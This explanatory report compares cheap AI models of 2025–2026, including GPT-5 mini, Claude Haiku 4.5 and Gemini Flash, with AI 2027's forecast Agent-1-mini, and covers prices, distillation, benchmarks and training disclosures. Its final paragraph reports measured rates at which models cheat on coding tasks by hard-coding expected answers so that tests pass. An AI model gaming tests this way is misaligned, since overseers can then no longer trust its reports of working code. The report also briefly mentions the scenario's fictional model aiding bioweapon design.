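# Cheap AI models of 2025–2026 compared with AI 2027's Agent-1-mini

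## What did AI 2027 predict about Agent-1-mini?

*AI 2027*, published online by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. It describes, a few months at a time, how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 onwards. In one of its two endings, machines are much better than the best humans at every intellectual task by December 2027. One of its smaller predictions is that in late 2026 the story's leading company releases Agent-1-mini, a model ten times cheaper than the one it already sells.

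OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell a flagship, the company's most capable publicly available model at a given time, and one or more small models that cost less and usually answer faster. It is now late 2026, so we can compare these products with AI 2027's prediction.

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the forecast, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, worked on it full time. Romeo Dean wrote the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

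Lifland explained the purpose of AI 2027 in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk. He said that many people had warned of what AI could do, but few had played the events through from start to finish, and that a concrete story gives others something to disagree with. On the largest questions, such as timing and the role of governments, the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely, but they also had to fill in many details that they knew were individually improbable. Agent-1-mini looks like one of those details, so the lack of an exact match among real products would be only weak evidence against the scenario as a whole.

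The late-2026 chapter falls within the period about which AI 2027 expresses the most confidence. Its forecasts through the end of 2026 rely heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI in the story speeds up AI research so much that the old trends no longer hold, and the stated uncertainty grows sharply.

### OpenBrain and Agent-1

AI 2027 invents a leading AI company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model that is especially good at AI research, and uses it internally. By early 2026 the company is making progress on algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would. Meanwhile, several rival models catch up with Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model until then. One of them is open-weight, which means anyone can download its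 trained parameters and run it. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1 to the public.

Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely fast, but it fails at simple tasks that take many steps, such as beating a video game it has not played before. *AI 2027* compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". Someone has to divide the day's work into smaller tasks and check the results.

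In a footnote, AI 2027 predicted that Agent-1 would score 80% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, which it equated with the performance of a skilled non-expert. It also predicted 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and 1.3 on RE-Bench, a set of well-defined engineering tasks in AI research. It likened the RE-Bench score to the work of top experts given eight hours. The scenario gives no scores for Agent-1-mini, so Agent-1's scores are the closest it comes to specifying how capable Agent-1-mini would be.

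### The late-2026 chapter

AI 2027 describes Agent-1-mini in a single sentence of the chapter "AI Takes Some Jobs". Rivals seem to be catching up again, and OpenBrain pulls ahead by releasing Agent-1-mini, which is "10x cheaper" than Agent-1 and easier to fine-tune for a range of uses. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples to adapt it to a use. An insurer might fine-tune a model on its own claims letters.

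AI 2027 then predicts that people will stop wondering whether the hype will blow over and accept AI as the next big thing. They will still disagree about whether it is bigger than social media, smartphones or even fire. The stock market will rise 30% over the year, led by OpenBrain, the chipmaker Nvidia and the companies that have made the best use of AI assistants. Ten thousand people will protest against AI in Washington.

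In the chapter, AI has begun to take jobs but has also created some. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI systems can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. People who can manage teams of AIs and check their output earn very well. Business gurus tell job seekers that familiarity with AI is the most important skill on a résumé. Many workers fear that the next wave of models will take their jobs.

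AI 2027's passage on Agent-1-mini does not say that OpenBrain made the model by distillation, which would mean training it to imitate Agent-1's outputs. It also does not say how close Agent-1-mini comes to Agent-1 in ability, or give a dollar price for either model. The next paragraph opens with a sentence about lost jobs, but that sentence concerns AI in general and does not blame Agent-1-mini. Describing a cheap, adaptable model just before lost jobs suggests a connection, and the authors may well have intended one, but they do not state it.

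AI 2027 is more explicit about the abilities and effects of a later cheap model, Agent-3-mini. In the chapter for July 2027, "The Cheap Remote Worker", OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini. The model is ten times cheaper than Agent-3, the same price ratio as between Agent-1-mini and Agent-1. It is less capable than Agent-3 but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. According to a footnote, OpenBrain distilled it from Agent-3 and designed it to run efficiently. In the scenario, Agent-3-mini is hugely useful for remote jobs, the hiring of new programmers has nearly stopped, and almost every white-collar profession has several credible startups trying to disrupt it.

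Not all of the July description of Agent-3-mini applies to Agent-1-mini. A real small model that could do most remote jobs by itself would have exceeded the 2026 prediction and been closer to the 2027 one. The July chapter also shows that the adaptability that makes a cheap model attractive to businesses can make it more dangerous. Outside evaluators fine-tune Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs detailed and apparently effective instructions for designing one.

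### Tokens, list prices and a sample bill

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of one. The list price is the published price per million tokens, with one rate for the text a customer sends (input) and another for the text the model produces (output). A list price of $1/$5 means $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

Suppose a firm wants summaries of long contracts. Each contract, with instructions, is 20,000 tokens, and each summary is 2,000. The prices below are invented, and the small model's are exactly a tenth of the flagship's.

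| | Flagship at $10/$50 | Small model at $1/$5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 input tokens | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| 2,000 output tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| One contract | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| 10,000 contracts | $3,000 | $300 |

The saving is tenfold only because both models use the same number of tokens. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and the customer pays for that reasoning as output. If the small model needed 8,000 output tokens per contract instead of 2,000, its cost per contract would rise to six cents, making it only five times cheaper. Staff time spent correcting its mistakes could reduce the saving further.

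AI 2027 does not specify whether "10x cheaper" refers to the price per token, the cost of a finished task or OpenBrain's own running costs. The list price per token is the easiest to check because companies publish it. Cost per task, which includes all tokens, failed attempts and human checking, matters more to anyone deciding whether to give work to a model.

### Cheaper than which flagship?

In AI 2027, Agent-1 is OpenBrain's best public model from early 2026 through the end of the year, because the company does not release its successor, Agent-2. Real companies replace their flagships more often. AI 2027 says in a footnote that OpenBrain would in practice release models more frequently, and that the scenario omits the smaller releases for brevity.

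A real small model therefore has two possible baselines: the same-day flagship, which is the company's best model when the small model comes out, and the matched flagship, which is an older top model whose test scores the small model equals. For example, a company might sell a flagship at $10/$50 in February, then in November release a new flagship at $5/$25 and a small model at $1/$5 that does as well as the February flagship on the main tests. The small model is five times cheaper than the same-day flagship and ten times cheaper than the matched one, so it meets AI 2027's tenfold price gap only if the matched flagship is the baseline.

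Each baseline has a weakness. A company can make the discount from its same-day flagship as large as it likes by selling a weak enough model, so that ratio means little unless the small model is also good. Comparing the small model with an earlier flagship of similar ability avoids this problem, but much of the price difference then comes from the general fall in prices between the two releases. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of capability falls about fiftyfold a year on average. At that rate, the price falls tenfold in around seven months and nearly fourteenfold in eight.

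If Agent-1-mini equals Agent-1 and appears eight months or more after it, a tenfold price cut is slightly slower than the trend AI 2027 quotes, so it is hard to see why the model would leave the competition so far behind. Perhaps the scenario assumes that prices fall more slowly for the very best models, or that rivals could not match Agent-1's ability at any price. The wording also allows another reading, in which Agent-1-mini is nearly as capable as the flagship sold on the same day, at a tenth of the price. That would be more impressive and fits the tone of the passage better.

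### A checklist

The passage gives eight points on which to compare a real model with Agent-1-mini. Two of them, ability and adoption, are inferred from the text around the sentence about the model, because AI 2027 does not specify them.

| Point | In the scenario | What would count as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2026 | A release in the last months of 2026, or earlier |
| Public access | OpenBrain releases the model | Ordinary customers can use it |
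| Price | A tenth of Agent-1's | A tenth or less of the flagship's list price, with the baseline named |
| Ability | Not stated | Scores close to the flagship's, or to those predicted for Agent-1 |
| Fine-tuning | Easier than with Agent-1 | Customers can adapt it more easily than the flagship |
| Leader's position | OpenBrain is clearly ahead again | Rivals have nothing comparable for some months |
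| Adoption | No figure for the model; the public takes AI seriously | Lower prices bring a clear rise in use |
| Jobs | Some lost and some created; turmoil for junior software engineers | Changes in employment that researchers can trace to cheap models |

Release date, access and list price are matters of record. Adoption and employment are much harder to assess, because they can change for other reasons in the same months that a cheap model appears. The scenario includes one rough measure of adoption, OpenBrain's revenue, which comes to $35 billion over 2026. This measure is imperfect, since a company that cuts its prices can sell far more tokens without earning more.

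### How the authors have graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (12 February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They estimated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means reality kept up with the story and 50% means it moved half as fast. Their combined figures ranged from 58% to 66%, which they summarized as roughly 65%. A plain average of the paces is 75%, but they preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and they did not want one subject to dominate.

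AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, in mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's revenue would be $18 billion a year, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion.

The AI Futures Project put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, while AI 2027 had put it at three to nine. With a lead that small, no company can expect a cheap model to keep it ahead for long, so AI 2027's claim about what Agent-1-mini would do for the leader's position was in doubt well before late 2026.

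The estimates have since risen. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update described the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, as "very on-point" and the mid-2026 chapter, on a national AI drive in China, as less accurate. It was too early to judge the late-2026 chapter. None of the posts the AI Futures Project listed between then and 2 October is about Agent-1-mini.

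The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if this estimate is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their comparison concerns the speed of research, and a company can do research quickly without selling cheap models.

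The pace estimates suggest how late a model could arrive and still fit the scenario. November 2026 is nineteen months after the scenario's publication. Events predicted for that month would arrive around September 2027 at 65% of the predicted pace, around May 2027 at 75%, and in January 2027 at 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo applied this kind of arithmetic to the scenario's later milestones, and product launches may not move at the same pace as test scores. Still, a small model that met the checklist in spring 2027 would be consistent with the 75% pace, and one that met it in 2025 would have been early.

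## How does a developer make a cheap model from an expensive one?

AI 2027 gives Agent-1-mini a low price without explaining how OpenBrain achieves it. Real developers can build a smaller model and train it to behave as much like the flagship as possible. They can also find ways to run any model on less hardware. Because a company can cut its price by accepting a lower profit, a low price alone does not prove that a model is cheap to run.

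### The cost of a token

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The ones it uses to produce a given token are its active parameters, and in some designs they are a small fraction of the total. The model multiplies the values passing through it by these parameters and adds up the results, so engineers usually estimate the work at one multiplication and one addition per active parameter per token. A model with 200 billion active parameters therefore needs about 400 billion operations per token, and one with 20 billion needs about 40 billion.

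*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) does not use this estimate for small models that read long texts, because relating each token to the earlier ones then takes a significant share of the computation. A small model may therefore save less computation on long documents than its size suggests.

Chips also have to read all the parameters from memory for every new token. At two bytes each, 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which hardware with a bandwidth of eight terabytes a second can read in a twentieth of a second. A single customer would therefore get at most 20 tokens a second, while most of the arithmetic units sat idle. To avoid this, companies batch many customers' requests together and use each parameter for all of them each time it is read. With 100 requests in a batch, the same memory reads yield up to 2,000 tokens a second. One limit on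 batch size is the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for each customer's text that the model rereads and extends with every token it writes. Input costs less to process because the model can handle all of it in one pass.

The computation needed for training also scales with model size, at about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a tenth of the computation. This may be part of why AI 2027 calls Agent-1-mini easier to fine-tune.

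A smaller model is usually worse, but a developer can compensate by training it on much more text. The usual rule for getting the best model from a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for a model with eight billion parameters. Developers of capable small models use many trillions, though each additional trillion helps less. Distillation can teach the small model more with each token.

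### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. A trained model gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For example, it is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but even less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A small model can learn from such differences in a large model's probabilities.

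For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. The model gives each token a raw score, z, then turns the scores into probabilities by computing exp(z/T) for each token and dividing by the sum of these values. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose the training text reads "The vet examined the dog", and the model has to predict the last word. To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three words are possible.

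| Next word | Target from the text alone | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability at T = 1 | Teacher's probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| carburettor | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A student that learns from the text alone gets the same target for "cat" as for "carburettor", but the teacher's probabilities show that "cat" would have been a reasonable guess. At T = 1 the two wrong words share only about 13% of the probability, so they have little influence on training. At T = 2 they share about a third.

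The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, combines the true answer with the teacher's softened probabilities:

L = α·CE(y, p_student) + (1−α)·T²·KL(p_teacher,T ‖ p_student,T)

- y is the true answer, here "dog".
- p_student is the set of probabilities the student gives at T = 1.
- CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives to the true answer. It is zero if the student is certain and right.
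- p_teacher,T and p_student,T are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For each word, it multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and the student's, then adds up the results. It is zero when the two agree exactly.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the true answer gets. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a low weight.
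- T² compensates for a side effect of the temperature. Raising T shrinks the corrections from the teacher's probabilities by roughly T², so without this factor a change of temperature would also change the balance between the two parts of the loss.

A student model might give "dog" a score of 3 and "cat" and "carburettor" scores of 1 each. It gets the right answer but treats the two wrong words as equally likely. The cross-entropy part of the loss lowers both wrong scores by the same amount. The teacher's part, at T = 2, compares the student's probability of 0.21 for each wrong word with the teacher's 0.24 for "cat" and 0.09 for "carburettor". It raises the score for "cat" slightly and lowers the score for "carburettor" much more. The student learns that a vet is more likely to examine a cat than a carburettor, although the sentence didn't mention a cat.

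Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, cut its errors to 74. In another run, they removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

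### Learning from the teacher's written answers

Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internal scores. In a simpler method, the developer gives the teacher a large set of prompts, collects its answers, often with the reasoning included, and trains the student to predict them token by token. Because this method needs only the teacher's text, a developer can also use it to distil a competitor's model without permission.

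The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this method in *On-Policy Distillation*. It trained a student model with eight billion parameters on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the student then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition math problems. Later gains took more training than early ones. By extrapolation, the student would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%.

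The student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. When it writes on its own, it eventually makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, and must then continue from a situation it never met in training. This leads to further mistakes, especially in long answers. The problem is known as exposure bias (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Letting the student write

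In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher scores each token. The score compares the probabilities that the two models give that token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the student gets a small reward. Training then makes the penalized tokens less likely. The teacher reads the student's answer in a single pass, which costs much less than writing one.

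Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student solved it as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens where the student's reasoning first went wrong. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

Averaged over many tokens, this penalty is also a KL divergence, but with student and teacher in the opposite order from the loss above. The earlier loss is highest when the student neglects an answer the teacher is likely to give, which pushes the student to cover all of the teacher's options. On-policy distillation penalizes the student most for writing something the teacher is unlikely to write, so the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering.

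Developers often use both methods in sequence. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), the student first learned from 20,000 solutions written by the teacher, with equal weight on the text and on the teacher's probabilities (α = 0.5 in the formula). The student then answered 50,000 new prompts four times each and learned only from the teacher's scores.

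### What the experiments found

The best-known comparison comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes open-weight models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team put its largest models through four stages of training after they had learned to predict text. For six smaller models, it replaced these stages with distillation, first on the teachers' written answers and then on-policy. To measure the benefit of the second step, the team took an eight-billion-parameter student that had finished the first step and continued its training separately with on-policy distillation and with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries problems and receives feedback only on whether its final answer is right.

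| Training of the student | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' written answers only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better result than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the GPU hours, probably because a right-or-wrong verdict contains very little information about an answer thousands of tokens long, whereas the teacher model provides feedback on every token. The advantage was nearly seven points in mathematics but only two in science. The GPU hours exclude the time spent training the teacher, but this matters little to a company that already has a flagship model.

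Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with its own software. The student that had scored 60% reached 70% after training on about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that this was 9 to 30 times cheaper than further training on written answers. The lower figure applies if the teacher's answers already exist, and the higher one if the developer has to generate them. Both figures depend on the extrapolation to two million prompts, because the company did not train at that scale.

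Most of the gains also come early in training. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a student model with 1.7 billion parameters learned mathematics from a teacher model with four billion. The student's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 24.1% in the first 50 training steps, then to 30.1% over the next 200.

These experiments concern the last phase of training. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied distillation in the first phase, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts the student's error to within about 1%. They found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's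 size. Given enough data and computation, ordinary training catches up.

OpenBrain already sells Agent-1, so it meets the first condition, as does every real company with a flagship model. However, the experiments only cover models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, so they do not establish the threshold for commercial models.

Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improved, the student had more and more trouble imitating it and eventually got worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A developer may therefore get a better small model by distilling from a mid-sized model than from its flagship.

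### What gets lost

Qwen's student uses eight billion active parameters, compared with 22 billion for the team's flagship. The student scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 and 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, while the flagship scored 85.7% and 71.1%. The student thus achieved almost nine-tenths of the flagship's scores with a little over a third of the computation per token.

The losses are larger for smaller models and harder questions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also gives the models' pre-distillation scores, which mostly reflect the effect of size. The flagship is in the first row.

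| Active parameters | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | MMLU (general exam questions) | SuperGPQA (specialist graduate questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 94.4% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 44.1% |
| 32 billion | 93.4% | 61.6% | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| 8 billion | 89.8% | 60.8% | 76.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 billion | 87.8% | 54.1% | 73.0% | 28.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 75.4% | 43.5% | 62.6% | 20.9% |

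The first model outperforms the second despite having fewer active parameters because it has 235 billion parameters in total. The four-billion-parameter model keeps 93% of the flagship's score in school mathematics but only 65% on the specialist questions. The table only partly supports the idea that small models keep their reasoning and lose their facts, since scores fall more in competition mathematics than on the general exam questions of MMLU. However, MMLU questions have four answer options, so guessing alone earns 25% and hides some of the loss. A small model that nearly matches a flagship on an easy test can fall well behind on a hard one.

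Thinking Machines Lab, citing Gudibande and colleagues (2023), warns that a student model distilled from a teacher's written answers may pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Such a model is hard to judge by reading its output, because its wrong answers sound as good as the teacher's answers. Busbridge and colleagues point out that the student can also inherit the teacher's biases, even if its own training data are free of them.

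On-policy distillation reduces the problem of accumulating mistakes but does not remove it. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of recent research, reports that scoring one token at a time was surprisingly brittle in long tasks. It is less clear whether students lose variety by settling on one way of answering. The Qwen team found no such loss in preliminary experiments, where distillation also raised the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right.

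Fine-tuning can undo some of this training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an eight-billion-parameter model on internal company documents, the model became worse at following instructions. The easier fine-tuning that AI 2027 describes might therefore cost less without producing a more reliable model.

### Running the same model for less

Distillation makes a small model better, and its size makes it cheap. Several other techniques lower costs without a teacher.

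A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion for each token. Before the final phase of training, it performed about as well as a conventional Qwen3 model that uses all 14 billion of its parameters, so it needed roughly a fifth of the computation for similar results. The design does not reduce the memory needed, because the chips must hold all 30 billion parameters.

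Developers can also store parameters less precisely. Thirty billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 15 gigabytes at four bits. Using four bits cuts memory traffic by three-quarters, but the rounding can reduce accuracy somewhat. Developers can also prune a model by removing parameters or entire layers that contribute little. They then retrain what remains, often to match the original model's outputs.

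Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. If the large model accepts three of four, it has produced three tokens in about the time it normally takes to produce one. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that a better drafting model made token generation over 15% more efficient, and that rewriting the software that runs on the company's chips reduced the cost of serving models by 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship at the time, did much of this work. OpenAI also trained the GPT-5.6 models to solve tasks in fewer tokens, which lowers the cost per task.

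Caching makes a model cheaper to run when requests repeat earlier text. An AI agent on a long task sends the same instructions and history to the model at every step, and the company can store the results of processing them and reuse them. OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input to GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current tier, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026). Luna's list price for input is $0.10 per million tokens, so if 45,000 of a request's 50,000 input tokens are cached, the input costs about a tenth of a cent instead of half a cent.

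On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to improvements in how OpenAI builds, serves and uses its models. The two savings OpenAI has quantified, 20% and 15%, together lower costs by about 30% if they do not overlap. OpenAI also credits better distribution of work across its chips but gives no figure for it. Either that improvement or a lower profit margin could account for the rest of the cut.

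Most of these techniques also work on flagships. They make a small model cheaper than last year's flagship, but they do little to widen the price gap between two models a company sells at the same time. If Agent-1-mini costs a tenth as much as an Agent-1 that runs on equally efficient systems, nearly all the difference has to come from fewer active parameters or a lower margin.

### What developers have disclosed

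Makers of open-weight models have explained the most about their methods. Fu, Huang and colleagues list the public reports on three Chinese models, Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, as describing on-policy distillation or a close variant. According to the online primer *Knowledge Distillation*, DeepSeek used a version with several teachers to make its V4 model.

There is also good evidence that Google uses distillation. Busbridge and colleagues list Gemini and Gemma, Google's commercial and open-weight families, among the model families for which distillation during the first phase of training produced better models than ordinary training. Their statement predates the Gemini Flash models of 2026, but it probably applies to them too.

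OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-6 Luna with methods similar to those behind its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company attributes Luna's low price to improvements in caching and in how it runs the model. "Similar methods" could mean that Luna learned from Astra, or that both models went through the same stages separately. Neither of OpenAI's July posts on the efficiency of GPT-5.6 mentions distillation. It is reasonable to suspect that Luna is distilled, because OpenAI has strong teacher models and an obvious incentive to use them, but the company has not confirmed it.

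Anthropic's statements are similarly general. The training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 included data generated inside the company, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *New Claude Haiku 4.5 Model Promises Faster Performance at One-Third the Cost*. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among its sources. Training on such data can mean distillation through written answers or something more modest, such as training on web pages that a model has rephrased, so calling Haiku distilled is also an inference.

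European law may eventually produce more detail. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and that the official template includes a question about how they generated synthetic data. Enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades the summaries. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) records Luna as a new model, not a fine-tuned version of an existing one. This does not rule out distillation, since a distilled model can also be a new model. The lab gave Luna's summary a C+ for transparency, mainly because OpenAI kept its descriptions general. Claude Haiku 5.5 received the same grade in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, and the lab could not find summaries for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash or Gemini 3.7 Flash.

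## How close did GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash come in 2025?

GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Flash came out between June and December 2025, about a year before OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini in *AI 2027*. They are the first real models worth comparing with it. Each came close to its company's flagship at the time on some tests. Each cost between a fifth and a third as much as that flagship, so none was ten times cheaper.

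Newer models have since overtaken all four. OpenAI has deprecated GPT-5 mini and recommends starting most new projects of the same kind with GPT-6.1 Terra, according to its developer documentation page *GPT-5 mini*. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one capability index. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, ranked fourth among 152 models on that index when it came out, and now ranks 61st. It scored 33.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while its successor scored 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*.

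### GPT-5 mini

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 in three sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists GPT-5 at $1.25/$10, GPT-5 mini at $0.25/$2 and GPT-5 nano at $0.05/$0.40. Mini cost a fifth as much per token as GPT-5, and nano a twenty-fifth.

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could use GPT-5 mini, mostly as a fallback for the flagship, GPT-5. Free users could send GPT-5 ten messages every five hours, and Plus subscribers 80 every three hours, before ChatGPT switched them to mini, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*.

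OpenAI published scores for all three sizes and for o3, its leading reasoning model until that day.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74.9% | 71.0% | 54.7% | 69.1% |
| Aider polyglot (code editing) | 88.0% | 71.6% | 48.4% | 79.6% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6% | 91.1% | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 85.7% | 82.3% | 71.2% | 83.3% |
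| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 24.8% | 16.7% | 8.7% | 20.2% |
| τ2-bench telecom (customer service with software tools) | 96.7% | 74.1% | 35.5% | 58.2% |

GPT-5 mini was about as capable as o3 overall. It beat o3 at software repair, mathematics and customer service, but was slightly behind in science and clearly behind in code editing and on Humanity's Last Exam.

The gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 varied widely by test. On SWE-bench Verified, mini's score was 95% of GPT-5's. In the customer service test, GPT-5 failed 3.3% of the tasks and mini failed 25.9%, almost eight times as many. To a business that has to find and correct each failure, that difference would matter more than the fivefold saving on tokens. Mini also struggled with very long texts. When OpenAI hid several similar requests in up to 256,000 tokens of text and asked for a particular one, GPT-5 scored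 86.8% and mini 58.8%.

OpenAI ran the reasoning models at high reasoning effort, which lets a model use many tokens before it answers. It reported that GPT-5 used 22% fewer output tokens than o3 on SWE-bench Verified but gave no comparable figure for GPT-5 mini. If mini uses more tokens than GPT-5, it costs more than a fifth as much per task. OpenAI also left out 23 of the test's 500 problems because they did not run reliably on its systems, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of other companies.

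GPT-5 mini clearly falls short of Agent-1-mini on fine-tuning. Agent-1-mini is easier to fine-tune than OpenBrain's flagship, Agent-1, but OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 mini.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025 at $1/$5. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, described it as similar at coding to Claude Sonnet 4, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Sonnet 4 had come out five months earlier at $3/$15. Developers could use Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic, Amazon or Google from the first day. Anthropic also gave it to free users of the Claude app, which VentureBeat called an unusual move.

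The Decoder reported that Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. That is a gap of three problems out of 500, so the two models were about equally good at fixing software. Haiku 4.5 did much better on OSWorld's computer tasks, scoring 50.7% to Sonnet 4's 42.2%, but this was still far below the 80% that AI 2027 predicted for Agent-1.

Anthropic's flagship by then was Sonnet 4.5, released two weeks earlier, also at $3/$15. It scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, about four points more than Haiku. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench, where a model completes software tasks by typing commands. Haiku scored 41.0% and Sonnet 4.5 50.0%, according to VentureBeat. The coding startup Augment found that Haiku achieved 90% of Sonnet 4.5's performance in its own evaluation. Anthropic chose to quote Augment in its launch post, so this is probably one of the more favourable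 customer results.

Haiku 4.5 did not match Sonnet 4 at everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which each model had 30 attempts at each of 32 hacking challenges from Cybench. Sonnet 4 solved 22 and Haiku 4.5 solved 15, or 47%. AI 2027 predicted that Agent-1 would score 85% on Cybench.

Anthropic also measured how often the models cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. On coding tasks on which earlier models had cheated, Haiku 4.5 cheated 6% of the time, compared with 1% for the flagship, Sonnet 4.5, and 60% for the previous small model, Haiku 3.5. On tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Haiku 4.5 cheated less often than Sonnet 4.5, 30% of the time compared with 53%.

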